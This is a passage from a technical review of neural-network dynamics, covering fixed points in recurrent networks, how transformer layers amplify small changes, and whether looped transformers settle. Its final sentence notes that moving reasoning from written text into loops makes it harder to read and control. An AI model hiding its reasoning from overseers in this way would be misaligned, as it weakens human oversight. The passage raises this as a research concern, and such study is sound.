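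Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, confirmed that the number of fixed points grows exponentially with network size, but not that the growth rate matches the Lyapunov exponent. They calculated a rate of (2/3)⁴(σ−1)³ near the boundary, much smaller than Wainrib and Touboul's. For 1,000 units at a strength of 1.1, Wainrib and Touboul's formula gives about 22,000 fixed points, and the newer formula gives just over one. Far from the boundary, at a strength of 4, Stubenrauch and colleagues found about 40,000 in a single network of 100 units.

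Such a list is too long to be a useful summary, and the individual points are not very informative either. In large networks, the fixed points and the activity lie at different distances from the origin. The motion predicted from the nearest fixed point had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the actual motion. Wang and Huang (2024), in *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space*, used a different calculation and also found that the number of fixed points increases sharply in the chaotic regime.

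However, Stubenrauch and colleagues found that networks with strong constant inputs can have exponentially many fixed points without being chaotic, so counting fixed points is not a test for chaos. Trained networks may also have far fewer fixed points that matter to their task. The three-switch network had ten times as many units as the one with 40,000 fixed points, but the search found only 26. That search started from states the network visits during its task, so it may have missed others elsewhere, but an explanation of how the network does the task can probably leave them out. The method would be hard to use on a trained network whose activity during its task was chaotic, such as one that imitates the weather.

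### Beyond laboratory tasks

Among language tasks, the method has worked best on text classification. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a study of networks that identify what a user wants, summarises the pattern found in earlier work. The fixed points for N classes form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, so two classes give a line, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. All these tasks consist largely of adding up evidence, which such attractors do well.

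A network that predicts the next word has to keep track of grammar, subject matter and much else at once, so a few slow directions may not be enough. The usual practice of searching for fixed points with the input set to zero can also mislead. Laurent and von Brecht's LSTM, described in the previous section, was chaotic when its input was zero and stable when it read real text, so its fixed points at zero input would describe dynamics that never occur in use. Using zero input was harmless for the sentiment networks, because the average word vector is almost zero and linearising around it gave the same results.

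Driscoll and colleagues similarly warn that fixed points may not describe a network well when its inputs change continuously or its task involves complex patterns. A network that plays a video game faces both, and none of the studies above analysed one, so it would be a guess to say that its play can be read from its fixed points. The 15-task networks suit this analysis better because their inputs stay constant for long stretches, which is partly why the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a set of test cases for models of neural activity, includes them. Sussillo and Barak, whose tasks were deliberately simple, said it remained to be seen whether the method would help with higher-dimensional problems.

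Some of the structures that fixed-point analysis finds in recurrent networks may also occur in other networks. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, trained recurrent networks to answer many yes-or-no questions about the same noisy point in a plane. The networks stored an estimate of the point on a two-dimensional sheet of attracting states. Small transformers given the same training also developed an internal estimate that a linear formula could read out. But a transformer has no repeated update over depth, and so no fixed points to look for there, unless it loops over the same layers.

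## Do the layers of a trained transformer amplify small changes?

In the models measured so far, almost every layer of a trained transformer amplifies some small changes, often strongly. Together, the layers amplify them much less than their separate effects would suggest. A typical change seems to grow in the first few layers, keep its size through the middle and shrink near the end.

### What each part does to a small change

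Jaca and colleagues derived the Jacobian of each part of a layer and measured it in a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained this model to imitate its much larger R1.

Normalisation acts first, because each block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The version in this model divides the vector x by its root-mean-square size, RMS(x) = ‖x‖/√D, where D is the number of entries. Its Jacobian is

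(1/RMS(x)) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The bracket removes the part of a change that points along x (the radial part), because rescaling undoes any change in length. The factor in front divides the rest by RMS(x). If x = (3, 4), RMS(x) is about 3.5. A change of (0.03, 0.04) lies along x and disappears. A change of (−0.04, 0.03) is at right angles to x, and its length falls from 0.05 to about 0.014. Normalisation shrinks the non-radial part whenever RMS(x) is above 1, and would enlarge it if RMS(x) were below 1.

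The feed-forward block in this model multiplies two transformed copies of its input, one of which has first passed through a smooth curve called SiLU:

output = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

A small change δx alters both copies, so the change in the output has two terms:

W_down [s ⊙ (W_up δx) + d ⊙ (W_gate δx)]

where s = SiLU(W_gate x) and d = (W_up x) ⊙ SiLU′(W_gate x). Larger values of s and d make the block more sensitive. Jaca and colleagues found that the block's largest stretching factor was above 1 in every layer, and that its mean squared factor was above 1 in all but the first few. Both increased towards the last layers.

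A formula based on the overall sizes of the three weight matrices and the average squares of s and d predicted the mean squared factor quite accurately. The formula ignores correlations between weights, as does the random-network calculation of χ₁. For this one average, trained feed-forward blocks behave much like random ones with the same weight sizes and activity. The prediction was worst in the second and third layers, where a few unusual tokens raised the measured average.

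For attention, let A be the table of attention weights, X the vectors of all the tokens and W the matrix that turns those vectors into a head's output, which is AXW. A small change δX alters this output by

(δA) X W + A (δX) W

In the second term, each position receives a weighted average of the changes at other positions, because the weights in each row of A are never negative and add up to 1. Jaca and colleagues conclude that A can only mix changes here, and that any stretching in this term comes from W. That is true of the largest change at any one position, but the total over the sequence can still grow. If 100 positions all put their full weight on the first token, they all copy a change in that token, and the total size (the square root of the summed squares) becomes ten times larger. Such copying could partly explain why attention's largest stretching factor grew roughly as the square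 root of the number of tokens.

The first term describes a shift in the attention weights. If a position has weight a, a small rise in its score increases that weight by a(1 − a) times the rise. This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.01 when a is 0.99, so the term vanishes only when a head attends to a single position. In the measured model, the entropy of the weights, which indicates how evenly a head spreads its attention, stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum. The scores also depend on products of token vectors, so longer vectors would make them more sensitive, but normalisation limits this. Attention's largest stretching factor was above 1 in every layer.

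The residual connection adds the block's output to the vector it received, so the Jacobian is I + J, where J is the Jacobian of the normalisation and block together. The squared size of a change afterwards is

‖δx‖² + ‖J δx‖² + 2 δx · (J δx)

The first two terms cannot be negative, so the change can shrink only if the third is negative enough, meaning that the block's response opposes the change. In a random network the third term averages zero, so changes don't shrink on average, but training can make this term negative. The identity I also carries forward the radial part of the change, which normalisation removes from the block's input.

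These parts can combine into a layer that roughly preserves the size of a small change, even though its blocks amplify the changes they receive. For example, if normalisation divides a change by 10 and the block then triples it, the block adds a change 0.3 times the size of the original to the residual stream. The total change is then between 0.7 and 1.3 times its original size, depending on the direction of the added change.

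### Following one change through the layers

Jaca and colleagues also nudged the vector of a single token in several directions and recorded the size of the disturbance after each layer. The disturbance grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters and a different architecture, and reported the same qualitative pattern.

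In the middle layers, the size of the disturbance was proportional to the size of the nudge. On a log-log plot, the fitted slope was 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality gives 1. This slope is sometimes called an exponent, but it isn't a Lyapunov exponent and doesn't measure amplification. The slope would be 1 whether a network multiplied or divided every change by 1,000. For nudges of the sizes tested, the product of Jacobians therefore describes these middle layers well, and there is no threshold beyond which the disturbance suddenly becomes much larger.

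Small changes contract at the end of the network even though the feed-forward blocks stretch most there. A block's largest and mean stretching factors don't determine whether a given change grows or shrinks, because the block's response can oppose the change already in the residual stream. Jaca and colleagues interpret the contraction as the model committing to a next word, though they did not test this separately.

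The length of the state itself can also change from layer to layer. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters, the residual vector grew by about 32% per layer over the first ten layers and 8% per layer after that, then shrank at the last layer, where the output of attention pointed against the final vector. If a disturbance shrinks along with the state, it may be no smaller in proportion, so a measurement of the late contraction should report the sizes of both.

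### How layers can stretch more while the stack does not

Farid instead measured the worst case, the direction that stretches most, in public checkpoints of Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). For single layers, Farid subtracted the growth of the residual stream, as described in the section on measurement.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
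|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers, corrected for growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of the whole stack, uncorrected | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Ratio of whole-stack stretching to the sum over layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The exponents of single layers were still rising at the last checkpoint, although the exponent of Pythia-70M's sixth layer fell from 0.53 to 0.22 in the first 128 training steps. The exponent of that model's whole stack stayed between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 (less than 3% of the way through training) onwards.

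Both results can hold because the layers stretch different directions. If six layers each stretched one direction tenfold and left every other direction alone, each layer would have an exponent of ln 10, about 2.3, which is close to the average for the trained Pythia-70M. If all six stretched the same direction, a change along it would grow a millionfold. If each stretched a different direction, at right angles to the others, no change would grow more than tenfold, and the exponent of the stack would be 2.3/6, or about 0.38 per layer.

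The real model lies between these extremes. An exponent of 1.11 to 1.18 over six layers means that the stack stretches its most sensitive direction by a factor of roughly 800 to 1,200. The ratio of 0.36 implies that this factor could have been over a hundred million if each layer had most stretched the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Before training, the actual factor was about 185 and the limit was about 2,400. Training therefore raised the limit more than 40,000-fold, but the actual stretching only several-fold.

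Even that increase may come mostly from growth in the residual stream, which Farid did not subtract for the whole stack. The published averages can be used to estimate this growth roughly. Dividing the whole-stack exponent by the ratio gives the uncorrected average for single layers, and subtracting the corrected average from that gives the growth of the stream. After this growth is removed, the whole stack of the trained Pythia-70M has an exponent of about 0.2 to 0.35 per layer, compared with about 0.3 before training. Over six layers, the trained model's exponent multiplies the worst-case change by perhaps four to eight relative to the size of the state. For Pythia-160M, the same calculation gives a factor of about eight before training and four after, but a difference this small could be due to rounding in the published figures.

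These measurements come from only eight short prompts. The state's size is measured across all tokens together, so one token with an unusually long vector could dominate the estimate of growth. Farid lists the behaviour of models above a billion parameters as an open problem.

### Seven directions out of 4,096

The largest stretching factor describes only one direction. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) calculated the full Jacobian of every layer in three larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo, it also analysed the untrained network and a checkpoint from partway through training.

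Fernando and Guitchounts first compared the 64 input directions to which each layer responds most strongly with the 64 output directions in which those responses appear. The overlap is 1 if the two sets are the same, as in a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29. Early layers, which they call rotation-dominated, therefore turn a change into new directions, while late layers come closer to stretching or shrinking it without turning it.

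The near-symmetry of late layers seems to come mainly from the residual connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity from each Jacobian, the overlap for the remainder stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. Over the same layers, the share of the Jacobian's size due to the block fell from 0.96 to 0.52. The late blocks still turn changes into new directions, but they alter the residual stream less, so more of each change passes through intact.

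They also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. This is weak evidence of anything the network has learned, because almost 99% of the eigenvalues are also complex in a matrix of the same size filled with independent normal random numbers, which has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average.

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and calculated the effective rank of the product:

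effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σ σⱼ²

where the σᵢ are the stretching factors of its separate directions. Two equal factors give an effective rank of 2, and factors of 10 and 1 give about 1.06. For Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of 4,096 directions. Gemma's 42 layers gave 5.9 out of 2,560.

A low effective rank is good evidence that a network amplifies a few directions much more than the rest, but it doesn't show that the rest vanish, because effective rank compares directions with the strongest ones. If a network stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the other 4,089 unchanged, its effective rank would be about 7, although it had lost nothing. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the low effective rank is a bottleneck that limits how many independent features one pass can carry from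 input to output, but the rank alone doesn't establish this. It also describes small changes around particular states, and the difference between two sentences is not a small change.

### What training and non-normality contribute

In the untrained OLMo network, the layers beyond the first were already nearly symmetric, with an average overlap of 0.95 in the middle and 0.98 near the end, so the near-symmetry of the late layers comes from the design. Training reduced these overlaps to 0.65 and 0.86 and lowered the average for the first five layers from 0.64 to 0.43, which means it makes the earlier layers rotate more.

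Training also lowered the effective rank of the full product roughly eightfold, from about 326 to about 42 in the main analysis (an appendix gives 55.5 for the trained model). The paper describes the fall as two orders of magnitude, but that compares the trained stack with a single untrained layer, whose effective rank was about 4,006. The true fall between the two full stacks may be more than eightfold, because the calculation kept only 512 directions as it multiplied the layers together, which capped the value for the untrained stack at 512.

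In Llama, the overlap between the 64 output directions that one layer stretches most and the 64 input directions that matter most to the next layer was about the chance level. In trained OLMo it was twice the chance level, but still only 0.032. These results fit Farid's finding that consecutive layers mostly stretch different directions, and they come from models about fifty times as large as the larger Pythia.

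To test whether non-normality causes the low effective rank, Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into two parts:

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Here Q is a change of coordinates that preserves lengths, Λ contains the eigenvalues and N contains the non-normal part. The two-by-two matrix M from the section on measurement already has this form, with its eigenvalues of 0.5 in Λ and its off-diagonal 10 in N. Setting N to zero leaves a matrix that halves every vector, with no temporary growth. Fernando and Guitchounts rescaled N in every layer without changing the eigenvalues, then multiplied the layers together again.

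| Effective rank of the whole stack | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three trained models and had almost no effect on the untrained one. Increasing N also increased the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude, as expected from temporary amplification. In a control, replacing N with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the particular structure of N matters, not just its size.

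This result supports the claim that non-normality concentrates the stretching, but non-normality probably isn't the whole explanation. With the non-normal part removed, Llama still has an effective rank of 45 out of 4,096, compared with at least a few hundred for the untrained OLMo. The eigenvalues and the coordinates Q must account for the rest of the concentration. The test also used the product of Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages as a linear approximation of the network, so it doesn't show how removing the non-normal part from the real network would change its predictions.

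Fernando and Guitchounts also limited their analysis by passing one token at a time through each layer. A token that can attend only to itself has an attention weight of exactly 1, so a(1 − a) in the attention derivation is zero and the weight cannot change. Their Jacobians therefore leave out the effect of changing attention weights, along with all effects of one token on another. They include only the effects of normalisation, the feed-forward block and the fixed part of attention on a single vector.

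Fernando and Guitchounts also asked which coordinates of the residual stream the layers amplify. They grouped coordinates whose activity rose and fell together, then looked for those linked to several groups. Untrained OLMo amplified these bridging coordinates about as much as the others. By the end of training, 24 of its 32 layers amplified them significantly more than coordinates linked mainly to one group, as did 16 of 32 layers in Llama. Gemma mostly showed the reverse, with 13 of 42 layers amplifying them less and 4 amplifying them more. The typical difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo and an eighth in Llama, so whether a coordinate bridges groups is a poor predictor of how much it is amplified.

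### Are the deep layers chaotic?

Li and colleagues argue that language models are chaotic and that the chaos is in their deep layers. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the sentence "Cats are animals" and changed a single number in one token's vector, either by 0.01 or by 1% of its value. They did this at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. For every entry in the layers that followed, they calculated

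ln(change in the entry / size of the original change)

and called the entry divergent if the result was positive and convergent if it was negative. Shallow layers mostly converged and deep ones showed pronounced divergence.

Jaca and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with growth early and contraction late. The difference may be due to the measure. Suppose a layer takes a change in one entry and spreads it evenly over all 5,120 entries of the vector, keeping its total size the same. Each entry then changes by only 1/√5,120, or 1.4%, of the original amount. Li and colleagues' formula gives −4.3 for every entry and labels them all convergent, even though the total disturbance has not shrunk. A disturbance that stays concentrated in a few entries would look more divergent than one of the same total size that spreads out. Li and colleagues' published example also uses only one short sentence,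 with changes to two hand-picked coordinates, although they say that other inputs showed the same pattern in a separate analysis of vector lengths.

Their second piece of evidence is a test in which they set to zero the 5% of outputs with the smallest absolute values in each layer. The model's accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. Zeroing these outputs disturbs the network 40 times during each pass, so it doesn't test sensitivity to a slightly different starting state. Accuracy could also fall in a network where every disturbance died out, because each layer adds a new one.

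Even large displacements can fade. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, moved the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid spanning the two directions in which it varies most, then let the remaining layers run. After displacements in layers 7, 15 and 23, the path tended to return towards its usual course. It recovered worst from displacements in layers 0 and 31. Recovery may have been poor at layer 31 because so little of the network was left to correct the displacement. The experiment used one prompt and followed the path in only two directions, so it does not show that the whole state recovered.

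The same paper plots the value of individual coordinates against their rate of change from layer to layer. It reports that they circle about 11 times, and compares this with unstable periodic orbits. Any quantity that rises and falls will circle on such a plot, because it moves right while its rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. The circles show that the coordinates fluctuate in an ordered sequence over the layers. A periodic orbit would require the same rule to be applied repeatedly, but Llama's layers all have different weights.

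### Do tokens draw together?

One branch of theory predicts order over depth. The mathematician Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues treat each token as a point on a sphere and depth as continuous time. Attention moves each point towards a weighted average of the others, with more weight on those that are already close. Farid, who reviews this work, shows what happens in the simplest case, where the points lie on a circle and all the weights are equal. The angle ψᵢ of token i then changes at the rate

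dψᵢ/dt = (1/n) Σⱼ sin(ψⱼ − ψᵢ)

This is the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how metronomes on a shared board synchronize. With two tokens, the angle D between them obeys dD/dt = −sin D, so a small gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). Differences between tokens shrink, but a change that turns all of them by the same angle persists because it doesn't affect how they move relative to each other. The direction they end up sharing therefore depends on where they started.

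When the weights depend strongly on closeness, the theory predicts that several clusters form and merge only after an exponentially long time. A network with a few dozen layers would end long before they merged.

Farid tested the prediction on GPT-2 with 20 prompts. The test scales each token's vector to length one and takes the length of their average, which is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they point in many directions. With random weights, this measure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, the vectors already shared a strong common direction on entering the first layer, where the measure was 0.81, and the layers changed it little, keeping it between 0.76 and 0.87.

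Clustering describes the random GPT-2 well but the trained model poorly. The simplified theory leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the learned matrices that determine what attention compares and passes on. Farid suggests that these may act like differences between the natural speeds of the metronomes, which make it harder for them to fall into step, but has not tested this.

### Is "chaotic" the right word?

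A single pass through 28 or 32 different layers is too short to be chaotic in the strict sense, and it may not amplify small changes much. Pythia-70M, which has six layers, has an estimated exponent of 0.2 to 0.35 per layer after subtracting the growth of the residual stream. At that rate, a difference one millionth the size of the state would take about 40 to 70 layers to grow as large as the state.

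"Amplifying" fits the evidence better. Only a few directions grow strongly, so the direction of a change matters as much as its size. Two changes of equal length can have very different effects on Llama's final layer if only one lies along the most amplified directions. A single exponent does not capture this difference.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. They have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and the full Jacobians come from models with no more than about 8 billion. DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped to train the model that Jaca and colleagues studied, has 671 billion, and the companies behind the leading closed models mostly do not publish their sizes. Larger models may also differ in design. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, sends each token to only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, and a tiny change near the boundary between two choices can switch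 the block. A Jacobian does not capture the jump across that boundary, only the behavior on one side of it. Longer inputs could also matter, since attention's largest stretching factor grew with the number of tokens, and the measurements of whole layers used contexts of one or 16 tokens.

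## Do transformers that loop over their own layers settle down?

Most of the looped language models that researchers have measured settle, meaning that after several loops, another loop barely changes their internal state. But at least one well-known model keeps drifting, and among small models trained on Sudoku, the most accurate appear to be slightly chaotic.

### One block, applied many times

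An ordinary transformer applies each of its layers once. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into that block several times before it answers. Many designs add a few ordinary layers before and after the loop. Extra loops give the model more computation without adding weights or making it write out its reasoning.

If h is the state (the vectors of all the tokens) and e is the representation of the prompt that enters the loop, one loop computes

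hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, e)

Many models feed e into the block again on every loop, which designers call input injection. Others use e only as the starting state.

Fixed points and long-run exponents apply directly to a looped transformer, whereas they fit an ordinary stack of layers awkwardly. The rule F is the same on every loop, so a fixed point of one loop is also a fixed point of the next. The loop can run for any number of steps, so long-run exponents make sense. It is also simpler in one way than a recurrent network reading text, because e stays the same throughout and the loop is therefore a closed system for a given prompt.

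A one-number example shows what input injection does. Suppose each loop computes h → a·h + e, where h is the state and e is the input. If a is 0.5, h settles at 2e wherever it starts, and the remaining gap halves on every loop, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten. If a is 1, h grows by e on every loop and never settles. If a is 0.5 and e enters only as the starting state, h shrinks to zero and the prompt is lost. A looped transformer can therefore settle completely and still answer different prompts differently, as long as the prompt keeps entering the loop.

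### Which models reach a fixed point

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for 128 loops on 256 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

| Model | Parameters | Layers in the loop | Typical loops in training | Input injection | Reaches a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | No |
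| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 0.77 billion | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

Developers made Retrofitted Llama by turning the middle layers of an ordinary Llama model into a loop. The other three models had loops from the start of training.

For each layer, Blayney and colleagues measured the distance between the state on a given loop and the state on the 128th. This distance is always zero at loop 128, so only an early fall is evidence of convergence. In three of the models it fell quickly and stayed low, while in Ouro the state kept moving. The change from one Ouro loop to the next became small, but small steps are not enough for convergence. If loop t moved the state by 1/t, the steps would shrink toward zero, yet the total distance travelled would grow without limit.

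When a loop over a block of layers settles, it has one fixed point for each layer in the block. Suppose the block has two layers, A followed by B, and x is a fixed point, so B(A(x)) = x. Let y = A(x). Then A(B(y)) = A(B(A(x))) = A(x) = y, so y is a fixed point of the same loop started at B. The state keeps moving from x to y and back, but it looks constant if checked only once per loop.

The attention weights must settle too, because they depend only on the state. Blayney and colleagues proved that, from one loop to the next, a layer's table of attention weights changes by at most

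(B·κ/√d) × (change in the state)

where B limits the size of the layer's input, κ is the size of the product of its query and key matrices, and d is the width of an attention head.

In a few tokens, the state instead circles (an "orbit") or keeps sliding in one direction, as Huginn's developers had already noticed. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens when no instructions came before the question, and in 0.14% when the prompt began with a long description of the model's persona. With that description, about 3% of the questions had at least one such token. The team chose the detection thresholds by eye and warns that the exact percentages depend on them. Even in the prompt with the largest orbit, attention changed little from loop to loop.

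### What makes a loop stable

Blayney and colleagues also looped 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effects of design from those of training. Most designs settled with input injection, but none settled without it. The design that used Ouro's arrangement of normalisation did not settle even with input injection, so Ouro's drift may come from its design.

In models that leave the residual stream unnormalised, the update has the form

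hₜ₊₁ = A·hₜ + B·e + (output of attention and feed-forward blocks)

Without input injection, A is the identity matrix, which carries the old state forward at full strength, like a = 1 in the one-number example. With input injection, A is part of a learned matrix that mixes the state with the input. Under a standard random initialisation, the largest eigenvalue of A has a magnitude of about 0.82 in a wide model. In three trained models with retrofitted loops, it was between 0.45 and 0.52, so training had not pushed A towards instability. These values don't account for the attention and feed-forward blocks, which could still amplify changes, so convergence is likely but not guaranteed.

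In their controlled experiment, Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ in a 140-million-parameter version of Parcae. They trained versions with ρ from 0.25 to 1, varying the number of loops around an average of 8, with a maximum of 16, and then ran them for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the model's predictions got worse beyond the trained range and its attention patterns drifted. With ρ = 0.25, the predictions and attention patterns stayed steady. This is better evidence than the comparison of four models, which differ in many ways. It shows that stability helps keep a model's predictions from getting worse over extra loops, but it doesn't show that extra loops make a stable model more accurate.

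### The same stages on every loop

Layers of an ordinary transformer tend to specialise by depth. Some layers, often early ones, mix information between tokens. Middle layers hold the representations most useful for other tasks, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models often go through this whole sequence on every loop.

To measure mixing, Blayney and colleagues calculated how evenly each layer spreads its attention, then compared the profile across layers with that of a similar ordinary model. The correlation was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Retrofitted Llama's result is the least surprising, since it began as the model it was compared with. The profiles of Retrofitted Llama and Parcae also include the layers before and after the loop, which run only once and so contribute the same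 values to every comparison. Ouro has no such layers, so its lower correlation comes from the loop alone. Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's result to its normalisation of the residual stream at every layer, which prevents the very large activations that usually accompany these stages.

Because Ouro repeats the stages, its state at the end of each loop is close to a prediction of the next token, and the early layers of the next loop have to turn it back into something more general.

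### Is it better to settle or to stay near zero?

Blayney and colleagues did not calculate Lyapunov exponents. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, did so for small loops made only of attention, with no feed-forward blocks. Each loop computes

X → Norm(X + η·(C + attention(X)))

where C is the input, fed in every time, and η is a step size. They trained the models for 16 loops on Sudoku puzzles and tested them on harder ones with fewer digits filled in.

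Normalisation usually shrinks small changes, as in an ordinary transformer, and in a loop it does so every time. Tomihari and Karakida proved that one loop stretches a small change by at most

(g/R) · (1 + η·s)

where s is the largest stretching factor of attention, R is the length of the shortest token vector before normalisation and g is the largest of the scales that normalisation learns. For example, if attention stretches a change fourfold, with η = 1, g = 0.8 and R = 5, the limit is 0.8 and the loop shrinks every change.

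In trained models, normalisation lowered the largest exponent, and only models with exponents near zero reached high accuracy. The best had a largest exponent of about +0.1 per loop. Models with symmetric weights had negative exponents and did worse. Symmetric weights can guarantee that some quantity falls at every step, so the state has to settle, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Tomihari and Karakida calculated each exponent over 16 loops on one randomly chosen puzzle. Because full training was unstable, they trained the symmetric models and those without normalisation for only one pass through the data, instead of the standard 100 for Sudoku. The low accuracy of these models may be due more to short training than to their exponents. Two other experiments are more persuasive. Models with one or two attention heads did poorly and had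 lower average exponents than models with eight. Strengthening a penalty that pushed the weights towards symmetry also lowered both the average exponent and the accuracy. But the number of heads and the symmetry of the weights can also affect accuracy in other ways.

A positive exponent over 16 loops could reflect temporary amplification in a loop that would eventually settle. To check for lasting sensitivity, Tomihari and Karakida ran one model for 128 loops, made a small random change to its state and followed both versions for 10,000 more. The distance between them grew exponentially, which is good evidence that this model was chaotic. They also measured an exponent of about 0.2 in a looped model trained on a small collection of text. That model predicted text poorly, with a validation loss of 5.67 (a perplexity of about 290), so the result is little evidence about capable language models.

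A slightly chaotic loop and a slowly settling one differ little over a short run. Over 16 loops, an exponent of +0.1 multiplies a small difference by about five, and one of −0.1 divides it by about five. After 128 loops, both factors are about 360,000, assuming the difference is still small enough to keep growing. So whether settling is better matters mainly for models that run for many more loops than they did in training.

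A loop can settle on a bad answer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained a single layer, looped four times, to add four-digit numbers. Normalising only the input or output of each block let the residual stream grow from loop to loop, and accuracy eventually collapsed. Normalising the residual stream itself kept the state bounded, but the state moved towards values that gave wrong answers.

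The evidence favours loops that neither strongly amplify changes nor quickly erase them, but it doesn't show that an exponent of exactly zero, or just above it, has a special advantage. Blayney and colleagues also leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

### Looping longer than in training

Yang and colleagues propose a training method, STARS, that discourages the loop from amplifying changes. STARS varies the number of loops at random and adds a penalty for each training example based on the Jacobian of one loop. The penalty is meant to limit the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue rather than its overall size, because limiting the overall size would also rule out harmless temporary stretching. To save computation, the method estimates the eigenvalue with a single round of power iteration. One round is too few for an accurate estimate, especially for a non-normal matrix, so the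 penalty may in practice restrain stretching more broadly.

On the addition task, a model trained with STARS scored 100% however many times it looped. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Ouro on 400,000 maths problems, with and without STARS, and gave both versions five maths tests. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Loops | Original Ouro | Ordinary fine-tuning | STARS |
|---|---|---|---|
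| 2 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| 8 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 65.6 |

The method improved the best score and roughly halved the drop in score from four loops to eight, but eight loops were still slightly worse than two. The STARS model had also already been trained on eight loops or more, since its fine-tuning used between 1 and 16, with about one example in six running for more than eight. The result shows that Ouro became less fragile beyond the four loops of its original training, but not that it could make use of unlimited looping.

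In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) introduce Attractor Models, whose definition includes the fixed point. An ordinary transformer first proposes a representation of the answer. A smaller looped module then refines it, using a numerical method that finds the fixed point faster than plain looping. The solver stops when the state has almost stopped changing or when it reaches a limit. Training does not have to store every loop, so memory use stays constant however many loops the solver takes.

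At 770 million parameters, their model had a perplexity of 12.09 on held-out web text, against 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer. On two of four measures, it also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text, and it lost narrowly on the other two.

They argue that this training favours loops that settle, because the exact gradient contains the factor (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹, where J is the Jacobian of the loop. This factor becomes very large as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, which would discourage training from moving toward that value. However, the large language models were trained with an approximation that omits the factor to save computation, so their stability must have another source, such as the proposal, which enters the module at every step. In a test with a 60-million-parameter model, 99.7% of tokens converged when the proposal was added at every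 step. When it served only as the starting state, 12.4% converged and perplexity rose from 34 to 52.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also trained small models on about 1,000 examples each of hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Their 27-million-parameter model solved 91.4% of the Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for an earlier looped model of the same size. At 7 million parameters, a rival design did better than theirs, solving 74.7% compared with 54.3%, but it failed completely when enlarged to 27 million. These results count against the idea that Sudoku needs a loop that never settles, though the puzzles differ from Tomihari and Karakida's and the paper does not report exponents.

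In the language models, extra loops at test time didn't help, but they didn't do much harm either. Parcae's quality improved up to about eight loops, whereas the Attractor Models were best after one and nearly as good with none. The transformer that makes the first proposal had apparently learned to start near the fixed point, so the loop was useful mainly during training.

### What inspection finds inside the loop

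Fixed points are less informative here than in the three-switch network, where 26 of them summarised the whole task. A looped transformer with input injection generally has a different fixed point for every prompt, so listing them would not summarise its behaviour. If the model reasons in steps, it takes those steps before reaching the fixed point. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving reasoning from written text into loops makes that reasoning harder to read and control.

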